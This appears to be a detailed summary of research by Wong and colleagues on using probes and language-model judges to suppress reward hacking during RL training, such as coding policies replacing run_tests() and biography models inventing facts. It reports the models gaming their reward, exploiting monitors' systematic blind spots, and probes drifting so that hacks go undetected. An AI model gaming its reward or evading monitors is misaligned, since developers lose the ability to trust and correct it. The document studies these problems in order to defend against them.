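A coding run counts as hacking if hacks outnumber correct responses during training, or if the share of correct responses falls below about 6%, half the untrained model's rate. Wong and colleagues call the second outcome degeneration and treat it as a way of hacking the monitor. It occurred in only 12 of the 670 runs. The rule detects only widespread hacking, so a run in which 15% of rollouts are hacks and 20% are correct would not count. In the other two environments, the researchers compare hack rates on test prompts after training.

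### Real monitors and simulated ones

In most coding runs, the model still hacked whether the penalty came from the probe or the language model judge. Wong and colleagues then tested the trained models on problems without the flaw. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both groups solved far fewer than models trained without the flaw.

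To find out how much a monitor's accuracy mattered, the researchers simulated monitors with known error rates by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy at suppressing hacking and preserving coding ability.

Random errors are less harmful than systematic ones because the policy cannot learn to exploit them. If a monitor catches a random 70% of hacks and each detection subtracts 3 points from the reward, every kind of hack loses 2.1 points on average, and the policy can reduce the penalty only by hacking less. A monitor that always catches seven of ten equally common kinds of hack and always misses the other three also catches 70% of hacks at first. But the missed kinds earn 3.5 points and the caught kinds earn 0.5, so GRPO reinforces the missed kinds until the monitor catches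 almost nothing.

With the random monitor, a hack can still escape the penalty by chance, and the update then reinforces that hack. Over many rollouts, the effect of these escapes averages out because no feature of the response predicts which hacks escape.

### Whether hacking pays

Wong and colleagues compare the expected rewards under the 90%-accurate simulated monitor. A missed hack earns 3.5 and a caught one 0.5, so the average reward for hacking is

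0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

When hacking breaks out, about 35% of honest attempts are correct. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, their average reward is

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

The paper describes the last term as a penalty on a tenth of the correct attempts, but the average of 1.25 requires a penalty on a tenth of all honest attempts, including failed ones. If only correct attempts could be flagged, the average would be about 1.45. The simulated monitor flips labels regardless of correctness, so 1.25 is the right figure.

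An average over all problems can mislead, because GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt. On a problem that the policy solves with probability s, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.2 + 3s. With a 90%-accurate monitor, hacking earns 0.8 on average, so it earns more than honest work on any problem where s is below 20%. The untrained model's average success rate on the training problems was also 20%, so at the start of training, hacking earned about as much as honest work.

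*Steering RL Training* describes a run in which this margin was too small. One of the three runs with a 90%-accurate simulated monitor ended with a high hack rate. A few hacks escaped the penalty around step 50, and by about step 100 hacks made up 20% of rollouts. According to the post, a hack's expected reward was 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary wrong solution. The post suggests raising the penalty from 3 to 4, which would lower the expected reward for hacking to −0.10, but warns that this would also punish honest work more heavily.

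The same calculation helps explain why the real monitors failed. The table uses their error rates, measured on stored coding responses before training, and assumes that 35% of honest attempts are correct.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Other responses flagged | Reward for hacking | Reward for honest attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
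| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Language model | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

The probe flagged only about half of the hacks, so hacking already earned much more reward than honest work before training could affect the probe. The probe's failure alone is therefore not good evidence that the model learned to circumvent it. The 90%-accurate simulated monitor also caught far more hacks than either real monitor, which could explain its success even if the randomness of its errors didn't matter.

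The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy is a better test. It left a much larger incentive to hack than the language model did, but performed at least as well. This supports the view that random errors are less harmful than consistent ones.

Wong and colleagues found further evidence that a judge's accuracy before training poorly predicts the results of training with it. Qwen3 235B classified 85.7% of the stored coding responses correctly, and GLM 5.1, a stronger model, classified 85.2% correctly. The policy solved 12.7% of test problems after training with Qwen3 235B as the judge and 19.4% after training with GLM 5.1.

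Using a different judge to check the first may not help much. In three runs with Qwen3 235B, the first judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. When the researchers gave the responses to three judges that were not used in training, those judges' accuracy dropped by 30% to 34%.

### Representation drift

A probe's score can change because the policy writes different text or because the network computes different activations for the same text. Representation drift measures only the second effect. For a response y,

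drift(y) = probe score on the trained model − probe score on the base model,

where the base model is Qwen3-4B before reinforcement learning and both models process the same y. Suppose a hack scores 0.60 on the base model and 0.36 on the trained model. The drift is −0.24. The coding probe's threshold was 0.48, so this hack would no longer trigger an alarm, although not a word of it had changed.

The ordinary probes drifted by an average of −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). The drift appeared only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour, so it can't explain why the hacking started, which fits the calculation above. An evaluation at the end of training would have found both the drift and the hacking, but not which came first.

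The researchers also built a probe from examples of the actual hack. They let models learn to hack in three unmonitored runs, then collected responses from those models and the base model on held-out problems. The new probe had an AUROC of 0.98. They used it as a penalty in repeats of the same three runs and in seven runs with new seeds.

| Probe | Average drift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
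| Ordinary probe | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| Built from the actual hack, same seeds | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Built from the actual hack, new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |

This probe suppressed hacking with both the same and the new seeds. But on new seeds, the drift was at least as large as with the ordinary probe, so the probe got worse at detecting hacks even though the hack rate was low. The contrast between seeds is surprising, since they differ mainly in the order of the data, and the result for the same seeds comes from only three runs. Wong and colleagues consider it impractical to match a probe to each seed in most real training, because the developer would have to run the training once just to collect the hacks.

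These results make the success of the earlier post, *Steering RL Training*, less clear. Its probe, trained on the same kind of hack, held all three penalised runs to at most three hacked rollouts each, even though it classified only 80% of rollouts correctly during training. But the post did not measure drift, and the runs lasted only 200 steps.

The drift with the ordinary probe has more than one possible cause. Those models learned to hack, which could change how they represent hacks even without a penalty. The runs with new seeds are stronger evidence that the penalty contributes to the drift, because hacking did not break out in them. A drift figure alone does not show why a probe's reading has decayed or whether a developer could recover it.

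In one run, an ordinary probe became worse at detecting hacks while appearing to a developer to become more accurate. Its threshold was so low that it flagged about 60% of responses at the start. No hacks occurred, so every flag was a false alarm. By step 400 the probe flagged almost nothing, and the average drift had reached −0.2. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on stored hacks, the share it detected had fallen from 89% to 48%. If the policy had found a hack later, the probe would have missed about half of the cases.

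They recommend tracking drift even when the outputs look fine. This can take little extra computation, because a GRPO run with a KL penalty already passes every response through the reference model. A developer would only have to save that model's activations at the monitored layer and apply the probe to them.

### How strong the penalty should be

To compare penalties of different strengths, Wong and colleagues divide the average size of the penalty by the average size of the other rewards over the first 20 steps, and call this ratio monitor reward dominance. If the penalty averages 0.3 and the rewards for compiling and passing the tests average 1.1 in total, the ratio is about 0.27.

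They set the penalty to 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct solution. They also raised or lowered the monitor's threshold to flag fewer or more responses, and tried replacing the fixed penalty with one proportional to the monitor's score.

Higher dominance went with less hacking (correlation −0.65) and, for probes, with more negative drift, though that correlation was only −0.24. Squaring the correlations suggests that dominance accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking and 6% of the variation in drift. Under weak penalties, the policy still learned to hack, without first becoming harder to detect.

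Very strong penalties caused another failure. With a progressive penalty set to twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs degenerated and the policy returned only incorrect responses. At that strength the average penalty was close to the reward for correctness, so the combined reward only weakly favoured correct code.

The researchers also tested screening, which leaves flagged rollouts out of the update instead of penalising them. With probes, screening produced no drift, but hacking still emerged because the probes missed some hacks from the start. Screening did not help when a language model was the monitor.

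Even perfect labels did not make screening reliable. When Wong and colleagues removed every true hack from the updates, four of the ten coding runs still learned to hack. Their definition of a hack excludes correct solutions that also replace run_tests(), so these solutions stayed in the training data and kept reinforcing the behaviour. Penalizing the true hacks would at least have discouraged it. In the earlier post, penalties also suppressed hacking better than screening, although screening preserved slightly more coding ability.

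### Easier problems

The researchers also made easier versions of the coding dataset, each with 992 problems. The untrained model solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set.

Without a monitor, models hacked in every run on the hard set and in 60% of runs on the easy set, where hacking began an average of 70 steps later. Easier problems also reduced hacking in the monitored runs. Among runs with hacking, models trained on the easy set solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems than those trained on the hard set.

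Wong and colleagues continued the unmonitored easy runs to step 800 to check whether the easy problems had only delayed the hacking beyond step 400. The hack rates hardly changed.

Wu and Tang's experiments also support this, since Phi kept solving problems honestly once they were easier. One reason is that a higher success rate raises the expected reward for an honest attempt. With the 90%-accurate simulated monitor, that reward is 0.8 at a success rate of 20%, the same as for a hack, and 1.67 at 49%. But a developer can't always use easier problems, since a model has less to learn from problems it already solves.

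### Improved monitors for medical chat and biographies

Wong and colleagues used these findings to redesign the monitors in the other two environments. They lowered the thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced some hard prompts with easier ones. They also used the probes for screening instead of as penalties, and used a more capable language model as the judge.

In medical chat, the original probe did not reduce the hack rate. The improved probe lowered it by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to about the level of training without the flaw. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The improved language model lowered the hack rate by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy.

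The medical probe was still a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.65. At the original threshold it caught only 18% of hacks in stored responses, which helps explain why it had no effect. At the new threshold it caught 75% but also flagged 48% of the responses that were not hacks. If 20% of rollouts were hacks, screening would discard more than half of all rollouts, and about 11% of the rest would be hacks. The researchers chose this threshold using labelled responses from the same environment. A developer who did not know about the flaw would not have those labels, although Wong and colleagues suggest that the flag rate in the first 15 to 20 steps could be used instead.

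The results for biographies were more divided. The table gives the average scores on test prompts.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Without the flaw | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| With the flaw, unmonitored | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Original probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Original language model | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
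| Improved language model | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The improved language model eliminated the hacking, cutting the hack rate by 86.2 points, though correctness remained below the level reached without the flaw. The improved probe cut the hack rate by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of hacks in the stored responses but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Easier prompts and screening made the probe's results slightly worse, so not all the lessons from coding applied here.

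The performance measure for biographies is also unreliable. It adds the three scores with equal weight, apart from the deduction for simple prose. The hacked policy scores 1.46 on this measure, and the policy trained without the flaw scores about 1.40. Invented facts would therefore not have scored worse than honest work even if detail had been counted only once, but the clean runs did not learn to invent them.

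In the ICML 2026 abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong and colleagues report that the improved monitors reduced hacking "from 70-100% to 0%". They are more cautious in the later version, where they claim a return to the level before training for only some interventions and state that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.
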